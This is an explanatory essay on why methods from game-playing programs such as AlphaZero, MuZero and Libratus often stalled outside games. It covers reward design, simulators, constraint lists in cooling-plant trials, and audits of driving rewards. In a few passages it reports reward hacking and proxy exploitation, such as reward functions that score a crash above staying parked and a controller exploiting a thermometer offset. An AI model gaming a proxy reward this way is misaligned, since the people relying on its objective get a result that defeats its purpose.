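# Why methods from game-playing AI often stalled in the real world

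## How game-playing programs learn and what they were said to promise

Game-playing AI is the branch of AI research that builds programs to play chess, Go, poker, quiz shows and video games, usually to beat the best human players. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved partly by playing against another version of itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, as Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind these programs.

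Almost everyone who built game-playing programs had uses beyond games in mind. Developers named medicine, energy, materials, negotiation and weather forecasting as possible next uses for the same techniques. Some of these applications reached lasting use, some ended as demonstrations, and developers dropped others. Much of the difference seems to depend on what a game provides to a learning program, which is easiest to see from how the program learns.

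### Learning from reward

AlphaGo, its successors and the best-known video-game programs learned largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the field's standard vocabulary.

At each time step t, the program is in a state Sₜ, which includes everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces plus a few other facts, such as whether a player may still castle. The program picks an action Aₜ, which in chess is a legal move. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The rule that picks an action in each state is called the policy. In modern systems, it is usually a neural network, a very large adjustable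 formula that outputs a probability for every available action.

A move that pays now can cost more later, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over the future, called the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The value of a state is the return that a program can expect from there, on average, if it keeps to a given policy:

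V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

A policy's value has to be an average because chance and opponents also affect the outcome. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes prediction, which estimates the value of a fixed policy, from control, which finds the policy with the highest expected return. The strongest board-game programs do both at once.

A small change in γ can greatly change how much weight a program gives to distant rewards. OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. The program acted seven and a half times a second, so the change increased the time over which a reward lost half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even the longer period was only a small part of a match, which lasts about 45 minutes.

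### One training cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, is the cleanest case to study because it used no human games at all. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe one method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A training cycle runs like this:

1. A neural network with parameters θ takes in a board position s. It outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a single number v, an estimate of how the game will end. At the start the parameters are random, so both outputs are worthless.
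2. Before each move the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. A simulation travels down a tree of possible continuations. At each fork it favours moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that p rates as likely, and that have led to positions with a high average v. The share of simulations that went through each available move gives a second list of probabilities, π.
3. The program draws its move from π, then does the same for the other side. This is self-play: the program improves by playing against copies of itself. A little random noise at the root of the tree keeps unlikely moves in circulation.
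4. When the game ends, the rules of the game fix the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
5. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was about the positions in the game. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loss is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

and each of its terms has a plain job. The first compares the forecast with the result. If the network rated a position at v = 0.6 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.16; if the player lost, it is 2.56, and the parameters move a good deal further. The second term is smallest when the network's own move probabilities p match the search probabilities π. The search is normally the better judge, since it has examined hundreds of continuations, and this term copies its judgement into the network. The next search then starts from a better first guess. The last term,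 weighted by a constant c, discourages extreme parameter values.

This cycle is the only source of improvement. In chess, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated 44 million games in nine hours, and AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which is a fair indication of how much the network had learned about which moves were worth examining.

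### What came free with the game

No person judges any move in that cycle. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they did build in, which was mainly a perfect knowledge of the rules. The program used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game was over and to score it. This was very little compared with earlier chess programs, which were full of grandmasters' rules of thumb, but it is far more than designers have for a hospital or a power station.

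A chess player wants to win, and the score z records whether he did, so the reward and the aim are the same. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as saying that "games are a very, very unusual thing." It contrasts them with a self-driving car, whose makers must somehow put speed, law and the value of human life into one number.

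The rules also served as an exact simulator, a computer model of the environment in which a program can practise without real consequences. The roboticist Stein (2018) points out in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* that AlphaZero's search depends on predicting exactly how the board will look after each move and each reply. This is trivial for a board game but extremely hard for a robot in an unfamiliar building, and Stein doubts that more computing power alone would fix it. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that simulations gave her robots basic physics but missed the details of touching a surface, which matter most when screwing on a bottle cap.

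The program began with random play, so the earliest of those 44 million games were terrible, but a blunder in any of them wasted only computing time, and the program could try again. Rawat uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for the position of researchers who own their environment and can generate experience at will. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, identifies two central difficulties outside simulators: the large amounts of exploratory data that learning needs are often unavailable, and the setting changes enough between versions of a system that the developers may have to redesign it.

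Games also produced results quickly. At AlphaZero's training speed of 40 milliseconds a move, a game of a hundred moves takes four seconds. These results served as the evaluation signal, which is whatever the developers or the program use to judge whether an attempt was good. Self-play made this signal more sensitive because the opponent was always about equally strong, so a small improvement showed up in the results. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, roughly, that anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you.

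Later games were much less tidy than chess, and this was the argument for moving on to them. OpenAI wrote that games like Dota begin to reflect the "messiness" of the real world, where events flow on without neat turns. This is partly true, since a Dota player sees only part of the map and each character has about a thousand valid actions at any instant, against 35 or so in chess. Poker hides the opponent's cards. These features made the games harder to play, but the simulator was still exact and the winner was still beyond dispute. Programs could also still retry without consequence, and OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day.

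Dota met one of the four conditions less fully. Victory comes so late in a match that OpenAI trained its program mostly on a hand-made reward, so people still had to specify what good play looks like. They built the reward from kills, deaths, wealth and other statistics that human players watch. Such a reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real aim. When the team rewarded only wins and losses in a simpler one-against-one version of the game, training was about ten times slower and the program ended up weaker. The proxy could be wrong without doing lasting harm because every match still had a winner, and the team could check the proxy against those results.

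### What the developers promised

IBM moved fastest. On 17 February 2011, the day after Watson's victory, it announced an agreement with the speech-recognition company Nuance to develop and sell Watson's technology for diagnosing and treating patients. IBM and Nuance expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months (*IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology*, 2011). Two university medical centres, Columbia and Maryland, had agreed to help.

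In the Associated Press report *After 'Jeopardy!' win, IBM program steps out* (Robertson, 2011), Eliot Siegel, a professor at Maryland's medical school, predicted that in ten years using the program would be "a completely accepted way" of practising medicine. He said medicine would be harder than *Jeopardy!*, because each clue has one correct answer, while a doctor deals with several possible diagnoses and with information that is sometimes false or contradictory. He expected the team to manage the transition and called it "a really interesting challenge".

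The poker program Libratus, built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* names business negotiation, military strategy, cybersecurity and medical treatment planning as fields that could benefit, and the head of the computer science department looked forward to a phone that would haggle over the price of a car. The reasoning was that all of these involve opponents and hidden information. Sandholm said in an interview with Eadicicco (2017), *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the algorithms worked for any game of imperfect information and that companies now had "a strong reason" to start using them. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, a paper on the program, adds auctions,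 political campaigns and steering biological evolution to the list of possible uses.

Sandholm's claim was limited to situations that someone can model as a game. Libratus had such a model from the start. Sandholm told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose machine ran Libratus, that the program's strategy came from "just the rules of the game". A negotiation has no such rule book, so before the algorithm could begin, somebody would have to write one that set out the possible moves and what each outcome is worth to each side.

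DeepMind made its best-known statement on 27 May 2017, when it retired AlphaGo from competition after the program beat the world number one, Ke Jie. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, wrote that the team would turn to general algorithms that "could one day help scientists" with problems such as finding cures for diseases, "dramatically reducing energy consumption" and "inventing revolutionary new materials". This is a research direction with no product or date, and it is hard to see what would count as failure.

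OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in June 2018 that it would ultimately measure the success of its Dota system "in its application to real-world tasks". Jonathan Schaeffer, an expert on games and AI at the University of Alberta, thought the approach was promising for problems that could be framed as games, including war games. But he warned in New Equipment Digest's *Bot Conquers E-Gamer Teams in AI Breakthrough* that its need for large amounts of data and computing power limited where it could be used.

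In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, which had beaten two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, each by five games to none. The program had first learned by imitating human games and then trained in a league against variants of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) suggests that the network's ability to handle very long sequences might help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language, and that the league, which weeds out strategies with exploitable flaws, might make AI safer in fields like energy. By October, Fortune (2019) had added drug research and factory management to the possible uses.

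Most of these statements contain a "could" or a "may", so it would be unfair to read them as guarantees. But some were more specific than others. IBM named a product, a customer and a deadline, while the others mostly named fields. Watson can therefore be judged to have fallen short of what was announced in a way that AlphaGo hardly can, and a comparison of their records has to allow for that.

### DeepMind's account, ten years on

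In March 2026, a decade after the Seoul match, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the victory had shown him AlphaGo's methods were ready for the company's "real goal" of speeding up scientific discovery. His leading example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose database more than three million researchers now use. He calls AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical statements, the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. He also credits AlphaGo's influence for AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer algorithms, for an "AI co-scientist" that proposes hypotheses, and for some of the techniques in Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

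The list is impressive, but it comes from an anniversary essay in which the head of the company selected successes. It covers the three hopes of 2017 unevenly. Disease research has gained a widely used tool. On energy, the essay briefly mentions fusion research and tests of AlphaEvolve on data centres, and it does not mention new materials. Hassabis now says that specialised systems will not be enough for breakthroughs on the scale of limitless clean energy, or for diseases that nobody yet understands, and that general systems are necessary.

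In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation between Hassabis and Manyika (2026), Hassabis gives three requirements for the problems his company chooses: a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator (ideally both), and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. The last two come close to describing what a game provides. Hassabis thinks a lot of problems meet these requirements, which may well be true of science but much less true of, say, running a hospital ward.

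### Three meanings of "game-derived"

Hassabis's list mixes systems that are related to AlphaGo in quite different ways, and so do most discussions of the subject.

In the narrowest sense, a system is game-derived if it runs the same algorithm as a game-playing program. AlphaProof qualifies because it combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. The planned commercial uses of Libratus would also qualify. GeekWire reported that Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded, held an exclusive licence to the technology.

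A looser sense covers any system that learns to maximize a reward in a simulator, whatever algorithm it uses. Most attempts to control machines by reinforcement learning belong here. Their developers may never have used AlphaZero's code, but they also depend on having a reward and a simulator, so we can learn something about games when a project fails for lack of either one.

Some later systems share only a team or a brand with the game-playing programs. In 2018 Quanta Magazine speculated that a machine might learn protein folding as a kind of game, by trying to beat its own best score. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory, rather than through self-play. DeepMind's work on games gave the project its people and their confidence, and perhaps a taste for large search problems. The quiz program Watson searched documents for the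 most likely answer. Sutton and Barto treat only its betting on Daily Doubles, the clues on which a contestant chooses the stake, as reinforcement learning. Watson's later use in cancer care is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, but decent evidence about the move from a quiz with answer keys to a job without them.

### Demonstration, field trial, deployment

Success also needs a definition, because announcements use the word for different things. A demonstration means a system worked once, or in a test setting. A field trial means someone compared it in real use with the incumbent, which is the existing human or automatic method it has to beat. Deployment means it stayed in routine use. An application has stalled if its developers announced it and then withdrew it, or if nobody has shown that it got beyond a demonstration or field trial.

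These levels measure use, which is an imperfect measure of quality. A hospital or factory may keep a mediocre system because replacing it is a nuisance, and a company may shelve a good one to save money. "Stalled" is the least certain label. Companies seldom announce that they have stopped using a system, so in some cases the label is based on years without news, and a system still in use but not publicised would look the same from outside.

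The label also applies to a particular use of a system, so the same system can have different labels for different uses. AlphaFold is in deployment for predicting protein structures. Whether it is a source of new cures, the subject of the 2017 statement, has to be judged separately, by the drugs it leads to and their effects on patients. The AI co-scientist arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had already spent years developing and testing. That is a demonstration, and it somewhat resembles a game because the right answer was available to check against.

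## Writing a goal as a number: cooling plants, video compression and driving

The rules of chess define both the goal and which moves are allowed. Engineers who want a learning program to run a machine have to define the goal and the limits themselves. They usually do this with a constrained objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, subject to constraints that any acceptable solution must satisfy. For example, a cooling plant should use as little electricity as possible while keeping the building below a certain temperature.

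Constraints are convenient because they spare people from weighing things that are hard to compare. If the rule is that the shops stay below 25°C, nobody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a customer's comfort is worth. But a program like AlphaZero maximises a single number, so people must either build the limits into that number or enforce them separately. DeepMind found a neat way to do this for video compression and a laborious one for cooling. People do not yet agree on what the number for driving should include.

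### Video compression as a game against oneself

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, mastered chess, Go, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without knowing their rules. It learns its own model of what each action leads to and uses that model to search ahead. David Silver of DeepMind explained the reason for this approach in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, saying that the real world is messy and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works". MuZero's first use outside games was to help compress YouTube's videos.

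A codec is a program that compresses a video for sending and unpacks it for viewing. YouTube makes wide use of a codec called VP9. For each frame, VP9 has to choose a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress it. A low number keeps more detail and costs more bits. The user gives a target bitrate, which is the number of bits per second that the video may take up, and the task is then to

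maximise quality, subject to bitrate ≤ target.

All the frames in a clip share one budget of bits, so bits used for someone talking at the start aren't available for fast-moving sport at the end. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) scored quality by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares the compressed pixels with the originals. This score arrives once, at the end of the clip, like the result of a game.

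The standard way to handle the budget is to charge for it. The program then maximises

quality − λ × (bitrate − target),

where λ is the price of a unit of bitrate. The trouble is in choosing λ. A program that maximises this sum keeps adding bits until the next one would improve the picture by less than λ. For it to stop exactly at the target, λ has to equal the rate at which extra bits improve the picture at that point. This rate is different for a talking head and a football match, and it changes again if the user sets another target. Developers can fix λ in advance or let training adjust it, but one value still has to serve every video, and it will be wrong for most of them.

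Mandhane and colleagues tested a version of MuZero with such a penalty, and it did very badly even after several rounds of tuning. On average it needed 256% more bits than VP9's ordinary controller for the same quality. It exceeded its bit budget by more than 5% in a quarter of the tests, came within 5% of it in fewer than one in a hundred, and left most of it unused in the rest.

The alternative, called self-competition, doesn't need a fixed weight for trading quality against bitrate. For each pairing of a training video with a target bitrate, the system keeps a running average of the quality and overshoot (the amount by which the bitrate exceeded the target) of the program's past attempts. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats this average and −1 if it does not. The comparison uses only overshoot if either the new attempt or the average is over the target, and only quality if both are within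 it.

Suppose the program has been exceeding a target of 512 kilobits per second by 10 kilobits on average. An attempt that exceeds it by only 4 kilobits wins, even if the picture looks worse. Later, when both the average and the new attempt are under the limit, an attempt with a PSNR of 38.2 decibels beats an average of 38.0. The average improves as the program does, so it gets harder to beat, much as an opponent does in self-play. And because a win is worth +1 on easy and hard videos alike, nobody has to know beforehand how difficult a target will be.

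This method needs many attempts. The program has to encode each video at each target several times to get a meaningful average, and the work grows in proportion to the number of videos and targets. Mandhane and colleagues used 20,000 clips of three to seven seconds and five targets, which makes up to 100,000 separate opponents. This was feasible because a codec is ordinary software. With some 3,000 processor cores running the encoder, they generated 400 million frames, and training took 15 hours. Video compression is still very close to a game in that MuZero practised on the same program it would later control. It therefore faced no sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator acts in the real world.

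They then compared two versions of MuZero with the incumbent on 3,062 five-second clips:

| Controller | Bits saved at equal PSNR | Bits saved at equal VMAF | Tests over budget | Tests over by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP9's ordinary controller | – | – | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| MuZero with self-competition | 4.72% | 0.53% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| MuZero, augmented version | 6.28% | 1.88% | 16.1% | 2.3% |

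The augmented version gives some credit for saved bits when the program cannot improve the picture. This brings back a fixed weighting of bits against picture quality, but only for comparing an encoding with earlier encodings of the same video.

VMAF, in the third column, is designed to track how good a video looks to people. On that measure the saving falls from 6.28% to 1.88%. The program improved most on PSNR, the proxy that its training rewarded. Mandhane and colleagues point out that developers could put VMAF into the reward instead. That seems right, and the change would be simple, but someone would still have to decide which measure of quality to trust.

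DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that MuZero reduced bitrate by an average of 4% after it was launched on part of YouTube's live traffic. Rawat warns against confusing this with the 6.28% figure, which comes from offline tests on short, low-resolution clips. Four per cent is a modest gain, but engineers had already been refining codecs by hand for decades. Anton Zhernov, one of the developers, told Fortune (2022) that it was "one tiny step into the real world". A year later, Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) described a second step, in which MuZero also helped to decide how the codec groups frames and which ones it uses as references for others. This is one of the few cases in which a game-playing program's algorithm went into production more or less intact.

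### Google's data centres

DeepMind already had a result when it spoke in 2017 of dramatically reducing energy consumption. In July 2016, four months after the match in Seoul, Evans and Gao (2016) announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Google had begun applying machine learning to its data centres two years earlier, before AlphaGo's first win.

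The goal was easy to write as a number because data centre operators already used one. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A perfect site would have a PUE of 1, and anything above that is overhead. Evans and Gao put the reduction in overhead at 15%, which is smaller than the 40% reduction in cooling energy because cooling is only part of the overhead. A 15% reduction would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17.

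One group of neural networks, trained on past sensor records, predicted the site's future PUE. Two more groups predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check whether a recommended action would take the plant outside its limits. Because the objective and the constraints had separate predictors, nobody had to trade one against the other. A chart of a typical test day shows the PUE dropping when the recommendations were turned on and jumping back when they were turned off. The chart is a persuasive demonstration, but it covers only one day at one site.

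In this first system, operators carried out the recommendations themselves. They told DeepMind that they had learned useful tricks, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but that the work took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described the successor, which ran the cooling directly at several Google sites. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one expected to use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

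Most of DeepMind's account describes the safeguards around the learning program. The controller discarded any action whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It checked the rest against a list of limits from the operators, and a local system at the data centre checked them again against its own limits. If anything went wrong, the plant returned to its old rules, and the operators could take over at any time. DeepMind also deliberately kept the controller to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

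The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They were measured against the plant's own efficiency before the AI took control, so they could also reflect anything else that changed over the period. The 30% figure does not show a decline from 40%, because the two figures come from different systems and different measures. Still, the program was in routine use when Gamble and Gao wrote, and most announced applications did not get that far.

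### The rules that managers could not list

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to take the approach to buildings that Google did not own. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two sites: a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its unusually frank account of what went wrong is probably the best public description of how much work it takes to state a simple goal.

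The reward was simply the energy the cooling plant used in each five-minute step, with a minus sign in front. The constraints were more complicated, and Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits the settings themselves, for example by keeping a chiller's temperature setting within a certain range, and a program can always obey it by considering only the allowed settings. An observation constraint limits what the sensors will read afterwards, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. The program can only predict whether this constraint will hold, because the weather and the people in the building also affect the readings.

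At each step, the controller worked like this:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every action constraint.
2. For each of them, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded any combination for which a predicted reading, plus a safety margin, would cross its limit. The margin was larger where the ten networks disagreed.
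4. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again marking down those on which the networks disagreed. One time in twenty, it tried a promising but uncertain combination in order to learn from it.
5. If nothing remained, it handed the plant back to Trane's ordinary rules.

Luo and colleagues had considered penalties, since an occasional small violation of an observation constraint was acceptable, but they found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be. A facility manager knows that the water should not get too warm, but not how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to keep it half a degree cooler for ten minutes. Choosing λ for video compression was a similar problem, though there the difficulty came from the videos rather than from people.

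The manager also could not list all the limits in advance, though he could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation. Nobody had asked him for a complete list before, because the old control rules kept the plant within a small, familiar set of conditions where most of the things it must never do did not come up. An optimiser can try anything the list permits, so every omission matters. Some of the limits were also complicated. One capped a temperature using a nested formula of minimums and maximums over six other quantities, some of which were the manager's own settings and could change.

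The first list of constraints had several kinds of error, and the team found most of them by running the plant. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Sometimes the old rule-based system took a good action that the list had forbidden to the AI. Some limits were so tight that the old system broke them too. Each time, the engineers revised the list with Trane. The final specification therefore came partly from the trial, and it is hard to see how anyone could have written it beforehand.

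One of the program's discoveries shows how literally it followed the list. A thermometer inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the master thermometer, which had the 45°F limit. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the master thermometer read exactly 45°F. This was clever and legitimate, and it saved energy. But the constraint applied to the thermometer reading, not the water's actual temperature, so if the master thermometer had been the faulty one, the same method would presumably have made the water too warm.

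### Three hundred lessons a day

Each plant produced one data point every five minutes, or about 300 a day, far less data than AlphaZero got from its millions of games. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant, and the managers expected the program to perform as well as the existing controls within a few weeks.

The engineers had most of a year of records from the old system, but these were of limited use. The old rules were fixed, so many of the settings had hardly ever changed, and the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Such a network can be accurate on past data and still be useless for choosing an action. The engineers wrote dozens of small tests from their knowledge of cooling, for instance that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and used these to decide which network to trust. In the end they trained only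 on data from the periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. They also moved the decision about how many chillers to run from the learning program to hand-written rules, because its effects lasted for hours.

To compare the AI with Trane's existing rules, the team alternated control between them daily for about three months at each site, so that both met similar weather and crowds. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the comfort limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

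These savings are unsurprisingly smaller than the earlier 40% and 30%, and more believable. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trial, so the gain over an average plant might be larger. But the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and savings over a whole summer could well be lower. They shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is little left to optimise. The team could not test which of its many fixes had helped, because each comparison would have taken months.

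By the definitions used here, this was a successful field trial but not yet a product. Luo and colleagues write that for the system to be widely used, new sites would have to need far less engineering than these two did. The program must learn each building afresh, using a list of rules that someone has to negotiate with each manager, so it can't be extended to new sites as easily as most software.

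### Whether the cooling controllers count

Neither Evans and Gao nor Gamble and Gao use the term "reinforcement learning". Rawat counts the Trane trials but declines to count Google's data centres unless a public first-hand source shows that they ran on reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. In predictive control, engineers build a model that forecasts the effects of actions, and the controller picks the action with the best forecast. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, however, call their core algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the one in the data centres.

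That comes close to the source Rawat asks for, although "similar" is imprecise. The Trane controller is itself on the border between reinforcement learning and predictive control. It forecasts 15 minutes of energy use and picks the best forecast, which also describes predictive control. The case for calling it reinforcement learning is that its own choices, including deliberate experiments, supplied the data it used to improve its policy the next day. The data-centre controller also improved with new data, but Gamble and Gao mention no deliberate experiments, and they describe it as discarding uncertain actions, which is nearly the opposite of experimenting.

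Whichever label is used, these controllers had no opponent and no exact simulator, and they looked minutes or an hour ahead instead of to the end of a game. They drew fairly little on AlphaGo's methods, and their success is mainly evidence that a good measurement and a cautious design can make up for the lack of a simulator.

### From buildings to power grids

In 2017 DeepMind was also in talks with National Grid, the company that ran Britain's electricity transmission network. The two announced no deployment.

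Power grids are a harder case than buildings. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that researchers rarely let a learning program act on real equipment, and mainly do so in low-risk settings such as buildings. Work on the grid itself is still mostly in simulation.

Power systems also have a different kind of constraint. Most of their limits hold at every instant, and many are hard, meaning that no violation is acceptable. A video's bit budget covers the whole clip, so it can use too many bits in one scene and make up for it in the next. Su and colleagues point out that penalties cannot guarantee that hard limits are met. One study they describe penalised the program whenever a voltage strayed more than 5% from its normal value. This discourages violations, but a large enough saving elsewhere can still outweigh the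 penalty. Other methods block or correct an unsafe action before it takes effect, much as the cooling controllers did, but these depend on predicting the grid's response correctly. A wrong prediction is more serious on a grid than in a shopping centre, where it makes the building too warm for an afternoon.

### What a good drive is worth

A cooling plant has one thing to minimise and a long list of limits, but driving has several aims that constantly conflict. A car should arrive soon, hit nothing, obey the law, save fuel and not make its passengers sick. These aims can't all become hard limits, because a car can avoid all risk of collision only by staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, add that passengers, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators would each weigh the aims differently, and that the right balance may vary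 by region.

To see how researchers had dealt with this, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the total reward for a whole trip. They first compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that never leaves its parking space. Staying parked is clearly better, but under seven of the nine reward functions the crash scored higher.

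A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 400 points, which is more than the 0 it would score by staying parked. Raising the penalty to 5,500 points puts the outcomes in the right order, with −5,000 for the crash, 0 for staying parked and 1,000 for a completed trip.

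But the order alone is not enough, because the size of the penalty also determines how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues calculate this by finding the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for the trip. With the numbers above, p is 5/6. Five completed trips and one crash add up to zero, the same as never driving at all, so this reward would approve of any car that goes more than five and a half kilometres between crashes.

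The nine published rewards did little better. Even under the strictest, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where crashing is less of a concern.

Designers have a practical reason to use weak penalties for crashes. A program that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it may correctly learn that it scores better by not driving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept this but think designers can get around it by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, designers would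 keep the number that helps the program learn separate from the number that represents what people want.

Almost none of the papers kept the two separate. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, keeping straight or not changing lanes. Each of these proxies is sometimes wrong. For example, a driver should change lanes to get away from someone who is swerving. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This probably caught the worst cases of reward hacking, in which a program scores well in a way that defeats the purpose. But it also fits the reward to one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and nobody knows how the car would drive with the same weights if any of these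 changed.

Most of these researchers used the reward mainly to train the policy and judged the finished policy by other measures, such as the number of collisions. The audit also covers research papers, which may be a poor guide to how companies with cars on the road write their objectives. Unlike a match of Dota, a drive has no final result that developers could use to check a hand-made reward. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars cover between disengagements, which occur when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. This figure counts only distance and one kind of undesirable event, so a nervous safety driver who takes over often makes it worse even when doing so prevents collisions.

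Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers paid too little attention to reward design. It, too, listed conflicts between aims and dependence on region, weather and road type as unsolved problems.

### Driving learned by self-play

A program can learn to drive surprisingly well by playing against itself, even though the reward is hard to get right. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, where the policy controlled all the cars. Gigaflow generates 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy never saw a human drive during training, but it achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including tests with recorded traffic from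 real roads.

In a long test in the simulator, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) puts the same record at more than three million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. At face value, these figures mean the policy drives far more safely than people do.

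The weak point is the test environment, where the other drivers were copies of the same policy. The figure therefore measures how well the policy drives alongside itself. The three benchmarks were more independent, but as *CaRL* (2025) notes, they were also simulators, so the result shows that a policy can move from one simulator to another. Gigaflow represents the world as a set of vehicles and lanes, which a real car has to work out from cameras and other sensors. *CaRL* also scored 93.1 on one of the benchmarks, against Gigaflow's 93.8, using simple rewards and a thousandth of the data. Gigaflow's scale may therefore matter less for benchmark scores than for robustness to unusual traffic, for which *CaRL* recommends self-play.

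Success in self-play also means something different in driving than in chess. A chess program that beats strong copies of itself will beat most other players too, because the rules decide who has won. Much of driving depends on convention, such as who goes first at a narrow gap or how closely to follow. A population of identical cars can settle on habits that work well among themselves but confuse other drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to real-world use, since a policy that maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that policies trained through self-play often overfit to their own patterns of behaviour.

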